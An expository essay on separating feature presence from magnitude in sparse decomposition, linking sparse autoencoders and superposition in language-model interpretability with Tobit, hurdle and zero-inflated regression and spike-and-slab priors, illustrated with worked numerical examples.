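# Presence and magnitude in sparse decomposition: spike-and-slab priors, hurdle models and neural dictionary learning

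## Splitting an activation into features: which are present, and how strongly

Sparse decomposition means writing a vector of measurements as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a longer list. Neuroscientists tried it on natural images in the 1990s, and the vectors they found matched the activity of cells in the visual cortex surprisingly well. Signal-processing researchers worked on the same problem in those years, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain neural networks by their internal workings, have applied the method to language models since about 2023.

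A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation, which often has several thousand entries. Single entries are often hard to interpret. Researchers use sparse decomposition in the hope that the whole activation is a sum of features, each a fixed direction that stands for some property of the text, such as that it is in French or that the current word begins with S. Splitting an activation into features requires determining which features are present and how strong each one is.

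Statisticians also distinguish whether a quantity is zero from how large it is. Daily rainfall in a dry place, for example, is mostly zeros, and hurdle regression uses one equation for whether it rained and another for how much. Spike-and-slab priors, from Bayesian statistics, put some probability at exactly zero and spread the rest over a wide range of sizes. Compressed sensing is the study of when a modest number of measurements is enough to determine a long vector that is mostly zeros.

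### The working model

The model behind nearly all of this work is

x = Dz + ε

Here x is the activation, with d entries. The dictionary D has d rows and n columns, and each column is an atom, the direction of one feature. There are more atoms than dimensions (n > d), often several times more. The code z has one coefficient per atom, nearly all of them zero, and the noise ε covers whatever the atoms miss. It helps to split each coefficient in two:

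zᵢ = sᵢ mᵢ

The switch sᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The positive number mᵢ is the feature's magnitude. The support is the set of features with sᵢ = 1, and its size is the code's L0.

Separating the switch from the magnitude matters because their errors differ in kind. A wrong switch either reports an absent feature or misses a present one, while a wrong magnitude can be off by a little or a lot. But a very weak feature is hard to distinguish from an absent one. A feature with a magnitude of 0.01 produces almost the same x as an absent feature, and once the noise is much larger than that difference, a single activation gives almost no information about whether the feature is present.

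The model also assumes that features add. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving a vision network an image of an elephant, an image of a pink ball, and an image of both. The sum of the first two activations was close to the third. Over ten further examples, the match beat a baseline in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels, so the additivity comes from the network. For language models the evidence is more mixed. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak claim that some concepts are directions, since simple linear classifiers can read many concepts off activations, and adding a direction to an activation can change what a model writes. They also list a fair number of counterexamples to the strong claim that all concepts are directions, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat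 linearity as a useful approximation, which seems about right.

### Three atoms in two dimensions

With more atoms than dimensions, the equation x = Dz has too many solutions. Take two dimensions and three atoms of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose the activation is x = (1.2, 1.6), without noise. That gives two equations, z₁ + 0.6z₃ = 1.2 and z₂ + 0.8z₃ = 1.6, for three unknowns. Set z₃ to any number t, and the code (1.2 − 0.6t, 1.6 − 0.8t, t) rebuilds x exactly. Here are three of the infinitely many:

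| t | Code | L0 | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 2.0 |

These codes differ in which features are present. At t = 0, features 1 and 2 are present, while at t = 2 only feature 3 is. Reconstruction error is zero in every row, so choosing between the codes requires another assumption. If we assume that few features are present at a time, we choose the code with the smallest L0, and (0, 0, 2) is the only such code. Minimising the sum of absolute values, a stand-in for L0 that is much easier to minimise, gives the same code.

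Sparsity does not always identify the true code. Suppose the true code is (1, 1, 0), so that x = (1, 1). The code (0.25, 0, 1.25) also rebuilds x exactly and has two nonzero entries, so L0 cannot distinguish the two codes. The sum of absolute values is 2 for the true code and 1.5 for the false one. Minimising this sum therefore misses feature 2, reports feature 3, which is absent, and puts feature 1 at a quarter of its real strength. Sparsity identifies the true code only when the number of features present is small compared with the number of dimensions, and here two features are present in two dimensions.

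### Why anyone expects more features than dimensions

A neuron, meaning one hidden unit of a network and so one coordinate of an activation, does not always correspond to one feature. Early studies kept finding neurons that responded to unrelated things, most famously one in a vision model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little.

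Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect deliberately in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were nearly always active, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

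The extra features in the pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If one feature is present with magnitude 1, measuring along each of the five directions gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the remaining two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, but the 0.31 readings remain even though those features are absent. A threshold can filter out this interference when only one feature is present. When several are present, the interference adds up, so the scheme is worthwhile only for features that are rarely active.

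A space of d dimensions has only d directions at exact right angles, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Klindt and colleagues add a result from compressed sensing: if at most K of N features are present at a time, recovering the code takes on the order of K log(N/K) dimensions. With 50 features present out of a million, that is roughly 500, before multiplying by a constant that the formula doesn't specify. Doubling the total number of features adds only about 35 to that figure, while doubling the number present at a time nearly doubles it.

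All this makes superposition plausible in large models but doesn't show that it happens there, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are weak evidence for superposition, since Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The fact that dictionary learning finds interpretable features isn't strong evidence either, because it can find them even when there is no superposition.

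### What a sparse autoencoder does

The compressed-sensing argument assumes a known dictionary, but for a real network we have to learn the dictionary D and the codes together from a large collection of activations. The classical method alternates between searching for a sparse code for every activation with the dictionary fixed and adjusting the dictionary to fit the activations with the codes fixed. The search takes a lot of computation because it has to run again for every activation each time the dictionary changes.

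A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a shortcut in place of the search. Its encoder computes a code in one pass,

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

where W is a matrix of learned weights and b a list of learned offsets. Its decoder is the dictionary, which turns the code back into an estimate x̂ = Dz + c, with c another learned offset. Each coefficient zᵢ is a latent of the SAE. In the basic version, training minimises the average over many activations of

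‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Penalising L0 directly would be closer to the goal, but L0 is a count that stays the same under almost every small change to a coefficient, so it provides no useful gradient for gradient descent. The L1 penalty, however, can fall without any gain in sparsity. Making every atom ten times longer and every coefficient ten times smaller cuts the penalty by 90% and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each atom at 1.

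The ReLU encoder uses a single number for both presence and magnitude. A latent is on if its weighted sum is above zero, and its magnitude is that sum. The three atoms above show why this is a limitation. Suppose only one feature is ever present at a time. For latent 3 to equal the magnitude of feature 3, its weights must give d₃ a score of 1, with no offset. For latent 3 to stay at zero when feature 1 or feature 2 is present, the same weights must give d₁ and d₂ scores of zero or less. But d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, so its score would then also be zero or less, and no choice of weights can meet both requirements.

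A negative offset reduces false alarms, but it also shrinks the magnitudes of features that are present and can remove weak ones entirely. If the weights for latent 3 are d₃ itself and magnitudes go up to 2, feature 2 at full strength scores 1.6 on latent 3, so an offset of −1.6 is just enough to keep that latent off. The same offset reduces feature 3 from a magnitude of 2 to 0.4, and from a magnitude of 1 to 0. Several later encoder designs use separate components to detect a feature and to estimate its magnitude, partly because the L1 penalty also pulls magnitudes down.

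### Three ways to be wrong

An SAE can get the support, the magnitudes or the dictionary wrong, and a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the others. In the example just given, feature 3 has a magnitude of 2 but the SAE estimates 0.4, so latent 3 is correctly active but its magnitude is too small by a factor of five.

A wrong dictionary is harder to notice. If the dictionary contains only d₁ and d₂, without d₃, it can still reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, so the error is zero. The only sign of a problem is that an input with feature 3 alone now needs two latents instead of one. Someone looking at those latents would conclude that features 1 and 2 were present, so both the support and the magnitudes would describe the wrong features.

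The problem of identifiability is whether the data could ever rule out the wrong dictionary. Suppose a true dictionary and true sparse codes generated the activations. The model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together leave only that answer, apart from two harmless changes, reordering the atoms and stretching an atom while shrinking its coefficients to match. Fixing the atoms' length rules out the second change, but only by convention, so a magnitude of 2 on each of two features need not mean they are equally strong. In the classical theory, the model is identifiable when the atoms are close enough to perpendicular. Barez and colleagues think that strong overlap between atoms is probably unavoidable in language models, and SAEs trained from different random starting points often learn rather different dictionaries.

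The loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, so a low loss doesn't establish that a dictionary has recovered the true features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, treats recovery of the true structure as a separate outcome. Researchers can check recovery directly on synthetic data, because they made the dictionary themselves. On a language model, they can only test whether a proposed interpretation of a latent holds up. The survey also distinguishes recovery from whether a latent has a clear meaning, whether the model uses it in its computation, and whether it is useful for some task. The evidence for usefulness is mixed. In one benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in, a plain direction (the difference between two average activations) scored 84.5, while the same method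 applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the case for SAEs strongest in open-ended discovery, when nobody knows in advance which features to look for. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, long committed to breaking models down into interpretable components, has shifted substantially towards nearer-term safety work.

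Researchers now dispute whether an overcomplete dictionary is needed at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks (the layers where each hidden unit has its own nonlinearity) are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's latents. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the classic evidence for superposition in vision models. Cammarata roughly estimates that 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). More measurements followed in November. At Anthropic,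 Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a single model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. But when inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models, the number of neurons needed per token increased with model size, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if neurons prove to be the right features, much of the present problem remains. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the model's running state, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part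 2*, so a layer's output is still Dz, with a dictionary and a code that can be read directly off the model. Few of those coefficients are exactly zero, so someone still has to decide how large one must be before the neuron counts as present.

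## Choosing a model for the zeros: Tobit, hurdle and zero-inflated regression

Economists and ecologists face the question of presence in an easier form, because they can observe the number they want to explain. For example, a survey of charitable giving records a zero for each family that gave nothing and a positive amount for each of the others. The task is to explain the amount, y, using covariates, x, such as the family's income and age. Linear regression does this badly because it can predict negative gifts and treats the step from nothing to one dollar like the step from 100 dollars to 101. The usual replacements are Tobit, hurdle and zero-inflated regression, which differ in what they assume produces a zero.

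### Tobit: one index decides both

James Tobin's model, from 1958, starts from an index that can be negative:

y* = xβ + ε

Here xβ is a weighted sum of the covariates, with weights β that the regression estimates, and ε is normal noise with standard deviation σ. The outcome y equals y* when y* is positive, and is 0 otherwise. It follows that

P(y > 0) = Φ(xβ/σ)

E(y | y > 0) = xβ + σ φ(xβ/σ)/Φ(xβ/σ)

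where Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below c, and φ is its density, the bell curve. The first line gives the chance of a positive outcome and the second its average size when positive. Both depend on the same xβ. With σ = 1, they move together like this:

| xβ | Chance that y is positive | Average y when positive |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 0.53 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
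| 1 | 84% | 1.29 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 |

Under Tobit, an outcome that is rarely positive is also small when it is positive. The model would not fit rainfall data in which the weather stations with the fewest rainy days get the heaviest storms. As Wooldridge (2009) points out in *Hurdle and “Selection” Models*, a covariate can't raise the chance of a positive outcome and lower the average size of positive outcomes. If one covariate has twice the effect of another on the chance, it must also have twice the effect on the size.

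### Hurdle: one equation for each

John Cragg's hurdle model of 1971 removes the restriction by giving the two questions separate weights:

P(y > 0) = Φ(xγ)

f(y | y > 0) = φ((y − xβ)/σ) / (σ Φ(xβ/σ))

The second line is the density of the positive amounts, a normal curve cut off at zero and scaled up so that its total probability is 1. Tobit is the special case γ = β/σ, as Burke (2009) notes in *Fitting and interpreting Cragg’s tobit alternative using Stata*, so a researcher can test whether the extra weights are necessary.

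The hurdle model is also easy to fit. The standard method picks the weights that make the recorded data most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood, a sum with one term per observation. A zero contributes log(1 − Φ(xγ)). A positive amount contributes log Φ(xγ) + log f(y | y > 0). Grouping the terms gives

log-likelihood = [Σ₀ log(1 − Φ(xγ)) + Σ₊ log Φ(xγ)] + Σ₊ log f(y | y > 0)

where Σ₀ runs over the zeros and Σ₊ over the positive amounts. Only γ appears in the bracket, and only β and σ appear in the last sum. One can therefore fit a yes-or-no regression to all the data, fit a second regression to the positive amounts alone, and get exactly the same estimates as from a joint fit. The same split works for counts, where John Mullahy introduced the hurdle model in 1986. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, used it to judge predictors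 of car-insurance claims one part at a time. Among drivers with at least one claim, thirteen predictors together explained only 3.4% of the uncertainty about how many claims they made.

Wooldridge's example models the working hours of 753 married women, 325 of whom had no paid work. The log-likelihood is −401.30 for the part that predicts whether a woman works and −3,390.65 for the part that predicts her hours, which add up to −3,791.95 for the whole model. More education clearly goes with a higher chance of working (coefficient 0.131, standard error 0.025). Its coefficient in the hours equation is negative (−29.9), but the standard error is 22.8, so the true value could easily be zero. Tobit would have forced the two coefficients to have the same sign. In Burke's 6,378 observations on subsidised fertiliser in Zambia, distance to town, land, education and age all clearly predict whether a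 household gets any fertiliser, but none of them clearly predicts how much.

Separate fitting doesn't mean that one can interpret each part alone. The overall average is the product of the two parts,

E(y) = Φ(xγ) × [xβ + σ φ(xβ/σ)/Φ(xβ/σ)]

so even a covariate that affects only the amount has an overall effect that depends on how often the amount is positive. Burke adds that when a covariate pushes the two parts in opposite directions, neither equation alone gives the sign of the total.

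Wooldridge writes the outcome as y = w·y*, where w is a yes-or-no switch and y* is an amount. This is the same form as zᵢ = sᵢmᵢ for a sparse code. Here y* is always positive, unlike Tobin's index. The hurdle model's split also assumes that w and y* are independent once x is known. Wooldridge thinks it makes no sense to ask what y* is for a family that gives nothing to charity, because that would mean asking how much the family would give if it gave nothing. The question does make sense for job training, since one can ask what an untrained worker would have earned with training.

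A model can fall between Tobit's single index and two unrelated equations. *A Bayesian Adaptive Latent Mixture Model for Zero-Inflated Weighted Brain Connectome Analysis* (Huang, Chen and Zhang, 2026) models connections between brain regions, where many connections are recorded as exactly zero. The log-odds that a connection is present are a₀ + a₁μ, where μ is its underlying strength. A missing connection is evidence of a weak underlying pathway if a₁ is positive, but carries no information about strength if a₁ is zero. a₁ is estimated from the data rather than fixed in advance.

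### Zero-inflated regression: two sources of zeros

Surveys of risky behaviour contain zeros of two sorts. Some people never do the thing in question, while others do it now and then but happened not to during the study. Feng (2021), in *A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data*, calls the first sort structural zeros and the second sampling zeros. Diane Lambert's zero-inflated Poisson model of 1992 includes both. With probability π an observation is a structural zero, and otherwise it is an ordinary Poisson count with mean μ, which can itself be zero:

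P(0) = π + (1 − π)e^(−μ)

P(k) = (1 − π)e^(−μ)μᵏ/k! for k = 1, 2, 3, …

In a hurdle model for counts, zeros have a probability p of their own, and the positive counts follow a Poisson distribution with its zeros removed:

P(0) = p

P(k) = (1 − p) × [e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!] / (1 − e^(−μ)) for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Suppose 30% of observations are structural zeros and the Poisson mean is 2. A Poisson count with mean 2 is zero with probability 0.1353, so P(0) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1353 = 0.3947. Now give a hurdle model the same P(0) and the same mean:

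| Count | Zero-inflated Poisson | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1353 = 0.3947 | 0.3947 |
| 1 | 0.7 × 0.2707 = 0.1895 | 0.6053 × 0.3130 = 0.1895 |
| 2 | 0.7 × 0.2707 = 0.1895 | 0.6053 × 0.3130 = 0.1895 |
| 3 | 0.7 × 0.1804 = 0.1263 | 0.6053 × 0.2087 = 0.1263 |

The probabilities also match for every higher count, because (1 − p)/(1 − e^(−μ)) equals 1 − π exactly. No amount of data could distinguish the two models, but the zeros arise differently in each. In the zero-inflated model, 0.0947 of the 0.3947 probability of a zero comes from the Poisson part, so 24% of the zeros are sampling zeros, whereas the hurdle model has no sampling zeros.

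The meaning of "structural" also depends on the application. *A Probabilistic Model for Zero-Inflated Count Tensors with Structured Latent Representations* (Tuzhilina and Zhen, 2026) studies how often pairs of DNA stretches touch inside single cells. In its model, the Poisson count is the real number of contacts, and the extra zeros come from measurement failures. The paper calls the Poisson zeros structural, the reverse of Feng's usage, and calls a zero false if a failure has hidden a positive count. With the numbers above, failures hide a positive count in 0.3 × 0.8647 = 0.2594 of all observations, which is about 66% of the zeros. The most accurate rule would then label every zero false and be wrong about a third of the time. No rule can do better, because zeros with the same π and μ are indistinguishable.

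The two models stop being interchangeable when zeros are scarcer than the Poisson part predicts. Matching a zero-inflated model to a given hurdle model requires

π = (p − e^(−μ)) / (1 − e^(−μ))

With μ = 2 and only 5% zeros, π would be about −0.10, which is not a valid probability. A zero-inflated model therefore can't describe such data, although a hurdle model can. Feng shows that there can be too few zeros at some values of a covariate even when the data as a whole have too many.

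Feng ran simulations with 300 to 700 observations each, using negative binomial counts, which vary more than Poisson counts with the same mean. When the hurdle model was true, the zero-inflated model fitted worse if some groups had fewer zeros than a negative binomial distribution would produce, and equally well otherwise. When the zero-inflated model was true, it fitted better only if a continuous covariate had strong effects. This is expected, because with a single yes-or-no covariate both models can set the zero probability and the mean separately in each group, so they can produce the same distribution. With a continuous covariate, the two models produce different curves. Even when the distributions match, the coefficients differ. In one of Feng's examples, the hurdle model's zero equation has an intercept of 1 and a slope of 1, while the equivalent zero-inflated model's has about 0.60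 and 1.29.

### Telling structural zeros from sampling zeros

In the zero-inflated Poisson model, the positive counts alone determine the split between Poisson and structural zeros, because the ratio P(2)/P(1) is always μ/2. In the table this ratio is 1, so μ must be 2. A Poisson count with mean 2 is zero 13.5% of the time, so any zeros beyond that share must be structural. Tuzhilina and Zhen prove that no two choices of π and μ give the same distribution.

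All of this relies on the Poisson shape. For any π between 0 and 0.3947, dividing the probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on by 1 − π and assigning the remaining probability to zero gives a proper count distribution. Mixing that distribution with a share π of structural zeros reproduces the table exactly. The data determine how often each positive count occurs, but without an assumed shape, the sampling zeros could be all of the zeros or none of them.

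Even a correct shape may not help much in practice. *Structure learning for zero-inflated counts* (Nguyen, Van den Berge and colleagues, 2020) compares a negative binomial with the same distribution plus extra zeros, using the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. With 50% extra zeros, the paper's formula gives a distance of about 0.19 when the mean and the inverse dispersion parameter (small values mean high variance) are both 5, but only about 0.016 when both are 0.5. The two distributions are identifiable in theory in both cases, but telling them apart in the second would take a great deal of data.

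A continuous amount has probability zero of being exactly 0, so there are no sampling zeros unless something cuts off small values, as Tobit or an instrument's detection limit does. The analyst then has to use the values above the cutoff to guess how many lie below it.

Another way to separate the two processes is to include a covariate in only one equation, which econometricians call an exclusion restriction. This matters most in selection models, which let the switch and the amount share unexplained causes. For example, women who are unexpectedly likely to work might also work unexpectedly long hours. The model accounts for this by adding the term φ(xγ)/Φ(xγ) to the amount equation. This term is nearly linear over much of its range, so it is hard to distinguish from xβ if both equations use the same covariates. Wooldridge fitted such a model to the logarithm of hours, with the same covariates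 in both equations. The estimated correlation between the unexplained parts was −0.97, and allowing for this correlation changed the coefficient for young children from −0.585 to +0.208.

The fit statistics are another reason to distrust the +0.208. Allowing the correlation raised the log-likelihood from −3,894.93 to −3,877.88, but Cragg's original hurdle model, with a truncated normal distribution and no correlation, did better still, at −3,791.95. The large correlation may be making up for a badly chosen distribution. A covariate that affects only whether a woman works, such as a fixed cost of having a job, would help, but Wooldridge concedes that these are hard to find.

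### When the two components can swap labels

A yes-or-no outcome has no range of positive values, so there is no shape to use. Tomo, Eguchi and Yoneoka (2026), in *Zero-Inflated Logistic Regression Models with Shared Design*, worked out what happens then. Their model is

P(y = 1) = F(xβ) × F(xγ)

where F is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The weights β govern whether the event happens, and γ governs whether the observation escapes being a structural zero, for instance because the person is susceptible or because someone records the event. An earlier proof of identifiability needed a continuous covariate that appears in one component only. If both components use the same covariates, swapping β and γ leaves the product unchanged, so the two versions have exactly the same likelihood.

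Tomo and colleagues prove that under mild conditions, including at least one continuous covariate, this swap is the only ambiguity. The data determine the two weight vectors but not which vector belongs to which process. In their example, which used American survey data on self-reported diabetes, two solutions had the same negative log-likelihood, 1918.023. In one, age had a coefficient of 2.300 for the event and −1.251 for escaping a structural zero, and in the other these values were swapped. Someone who ran the program once would see only one solution and, depending on which, could conclude that age raises or lowers the chance of diabetes.

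Tomo and colleagues suggest choosing the solution whose event weights are closer to those of an ordinary logistic regression. This works well when structural zeros are few. In simulations, the average error on a coefficient of 1.0 was −0.019 with about 10% structural zeros and −0.648 with about 33%. Ordinary regression is a poor guide at the higher proportion because it ignores structural zeros, and they prove that it can even get the sign of a coefficient wrong. They present the rule as a convenience and advise using outside knowledge about the two processes when it is available.

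### The dispute over single-cell RNA

Biologists have argued about these models for single-cell RNA sequencing data, which look much like sparse codes. The method measures how much RNA each gene has produced in each cell. According to Jiang (2022), up to 90% of the single-cell data are zeros, compared with 10–40% when biologists pool many cells. A measurement may be zero because the gene is silent in that cell or because the experiment missed its RNA.

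Finak, McDavid and colleagues (2015) built a hurdle model for such data, *MAST*. For each gene, a logistic regression models whether a cell has detectable RNA, and a normal regression models the level, on a log scale, in cells that do. Both regressions include a covariate for the share of all genes detected in the cell, which stands in for cell size and measurement quality. When Finak and colleagues compared stimulated with unstimulated immune cells, they found 291 genes whose expression differed between the groups with this covariate in the model, and 1,413 without it. Many apparent changes in single genes were thus tied to differences that affected the whole cell.

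Newer experiments isolate cells in droplets and attach a barcode, called a unique molecular identifier or UMI, to each RNA molecule. Researchers can then count the original molecules instead of the copies made of them in the laboratory. Svensson (2020) argued in *Droplet scRNA-seq is not zero-inflated* that models of such data need no extra zeros, because ordinary count distributions already predict enough. Cao, Kitanovski and Küppers (2021) challenged this in *UMI or not UMI, that is the question for scRNA-seq zero-inflation*, and Svensson published a reply.

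A high share of zeros is weak evidence for a second source of zeros when average counts are low, and the two sides of this debate were partly describing data with different averages. In the droplet data that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, the median expression level of transcription factors, which are genes that regulate other genes, was 0.14. A Poisson count with that mean is zero 87% of the time. In a similar experiment with an older type of protocol, the median was 7.89. A Poisson count with that mean is almost never zero, so even a modest share of zeros would need another explanation.

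But a good fit without extra zeros doesn't prove that the zeros have only one source. Nguyen and colleagues found that models with and without extra zeros are nearly indistinguishable when means are low and variance is high. In their simulations of that case, both kinds of model recovered the links between genes about equally well, and they recommend the simplest model for such data.

Svensson's result is also a weaker objection to MAST than it may seem, because a hurdle model doesn't assume a surplus of zeros. It only gives zeros their own equation, which is unnecessary but not wrong if the count distribution already predicts them. *An evaluation of statistical differential analysis methods in single-cell RNA-seq data* still recommended MAST over four alternatives for data with many zeros.

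### What to ask about a zero in a sparse code

An encoder or a search procedure computes a sparse code from an activation; the code is not observed directly. One should therefore ask which step produced a zero, and whether that step can also return zero for a feature that is present. A cutoff can set a present feature to zero when it is weak, and a limit on the number of active features can do so when others are stronger.

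Models also differ in whether one number decides both presence and magnitude, as it does in Tobit and the basic ReLU encoder. When it does, the zeros carry information about magnitude, and the model may fit a rare but strong feature badly. When presence and magnitude have separate weights, it matters what keeps their roles distinct, because the diabetes example shows that two components with the same inputs can swap roles without changing the fit.

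Anyone who estimates how many zeros are missed features should state whether the estimate relies on an assumed distribution of magnitudes, extended below the smallest value the code records, or on outside information about presence. For a feature that is supposed to represent French, that information could be a label showing that a passage is in French. The label can be checked against the text, but the assumed distribution can't be checked below the cutoff because the code records no values there.

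## Putting a probability on presence: spike-and-slab priors

The zeros in a hurdle regression are visible, but noise and overlapping atoms hide the zeros in a sparse code, so we have to infer each switch sᵢ. Bayesian statisticians express the answer as a probability. They start with a prior distribution, which describes the values they expect before seeing the data, and reweight each value by how well it predicts the data to get the posterior distribution.

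A spike-and-slab prior treats a coefficient z as either absent or present:

z = 0, with probability 1 − w

z is a draw from G, with probability w

The point mass at zero is the spike, the broad distribution G is the slab, and w is the prior presence rate. The inclusion probability is the posterior probability that z came from the slab. *Spike and Slab Variable Selection* (Ishwaran and Rao, 2005) lists Lempers (1971) and Mitchell and Beauchamp (1988) among the first to use such a prior, with a uniform slab whose flat shape explains the name. They wanted to choose predictors for a regression, Y = Xβ + ε, which has the same form as x = Dz + ε, with predictors in place of atoms and the coefficients β in place of the code.

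In 1993 Edward George and Robert McCulloch replaced the point mass with a narrow normal distribution of variance v₀ and used a wide normal distribution of variance v₁ as the slab. "Absent" then means negligible, not exactly zero. George and McCulloch (1997), in *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection*, recommend choosing the variances so that the two curves cross at a "threshold of practical significance" δ, below which one would rather leave a predictor out:

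δ² = log(v₁/v₀) / (1/v₀ − 1/v₁)

With standard deviations of 0.2 and 3, for example, δ is about 0.47. A point mass corresponds to δ = 0, and the posterior will then include any nonzero coefficient, however small, given enough data. In sparse coding, data do not accumulate across activations in this way, because each activation has a fixed number of entries and its own code, so we cannot determine whether a feature with magnitude 0.01 is present under either form of the prior.

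### One noisy observation

The simplest case is a single coefficient observed with noise, y = z + ε. Let the noise have standard deviation 1 and the slab be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If the feature is absent, y is pure noise, with variance 1. If it is present, y is the sum of two independent normal variables and has variance 1 + τ². Bayes's rule gives

P(present | y) = w g(y) / [w g(y) + (1 − w) φ(y)]

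where φ is the density of y when the feature is absent and g its density when the feature is present. Dividing the probability of presence by that of absence gives the odds:

odds = [w/(1 − w)] × [1/√(1 + τ²)] × exp[(y²/2) × τ²/(1 + τ²)]

If the feature is present, its magnitude has a normal posterior with mean yτ²/(1 + τ²) and variance τ²/(1 + τ²), neither of which depends on w. With w = 0.01 and τ = 3, the posterior odds of presence are 0.0032 × exp(0.45y²), and the magnitude given presence has mean 0.9y and standard deviation 0.95.

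| y | Inclusion probability | Magnitude if present | Overall posterior mean | Share of variance due to doubt about presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.155 | 2.7 | 0.42 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 3.6 | 2.92 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.996 | 4.5 | 4.48 | 8% |

The last column comes from splitting the posterior variance of z into two terms, 0.9p + p(1 − p)(0.9y)², where p is the inclusion probability. The first term is uncertainty about the magnitude, and the second is uncertainty about presence. At y = 4 most of the uncertainty is about presence, while at y = 5 nearly all of it is about magnitude.

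The overall mean is a poor summary when presence is in doubt. At y = 3 the mean is 0.42, but the coefficient is unlikely to be near that value. It is probably zero, and if not, it is probably around 2.7.

Presence becomes more likely than absence at |y| = 3.57, which agrees with a general formula in *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models* (Banerjee, Castillo and Ghosal, 2021). The threshold is high because the prior odds are 99 to 1 against presence. This calculation allows z to be negative, but the magnitudes in the working model are positive. Restricting the slab to positive values and doubling its height roughly doubles the odds of presence for positive y, which raises the inclusion probability at y = 3 to about 0.27.

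### The Laplace prior and the lasso

The L1 penalty corresponds to a different prior, the Laplace distribution, with density (λ/2)e^(−λ|z|). It has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall exponentially. With noise of standard deviation 1, the most probable code under this prior, called the posterior mode, is the one that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

This estimator is the lasso. Apart from the scaling of λ, it has the same objective as a basic SAE with its dictionary held fixed.

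The lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero because its estimate is the mode of the posterior under a Laplace prior. That prior is continuous, so z = 0 has probability zero under both the prior and the posterior. Every feature therefore has an inclusion probability of 1, whatever the data.

Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian Linear Regression with Sparse Priors*, proved that the rest of this posterior is of little use in sparse problems. Suppose 10,000 coefficients are all truly zero, and each is observed once with noise of standard deviation 1. A common choice of λ for n coefficients is √(2 log n), which is about 4.3 here. The lasso sets a coefficient to zero unless its observation is larger than λ in absolute value, so it gets all 10,000 right about 84% of the time. A draw from the full posterior misses each coefficient by about 0.33, which puts it at a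 Euclidean distance of about 33 from the truth. A spike-and-slab prior with w = 1/10,000 and a slab standard deviation of 3 gives a root-mean-square distance of at most 3.

In general, by the theorem, the lasso posterior puts almost no probability within a distance of order √n/λ of the true code. With the usual λ, this distance is far larger than √(K log n), the error that the lasso estimate itself achieves (up to a constant) when K coefficients are nonzero. The proof covers only orthogonal atoms and a true code of all zeros, but that should be the easiest case. Castillo and colleagues explain the failure by noting that λ must be large to push absent features to zero, but moderate to allow for the magnitudes of the present ones. The result doesn't count against using the lasso to find a code, but it does mean that treating an L1-trained SAE's penalty as a prior won't give trustworthy error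 bars.

### What the spike-and-slab posterior achieves

Castillo and colleagues use a prior that models presence and magnitude separately. They first draw the number of nonzero coefficients, then a random support of that size, and then the nonzero values from a Laplace slab. Large supports have very low prior probability, so sparsity no longer depends on λ, and the slab's width can be chosen freely within broad limits.

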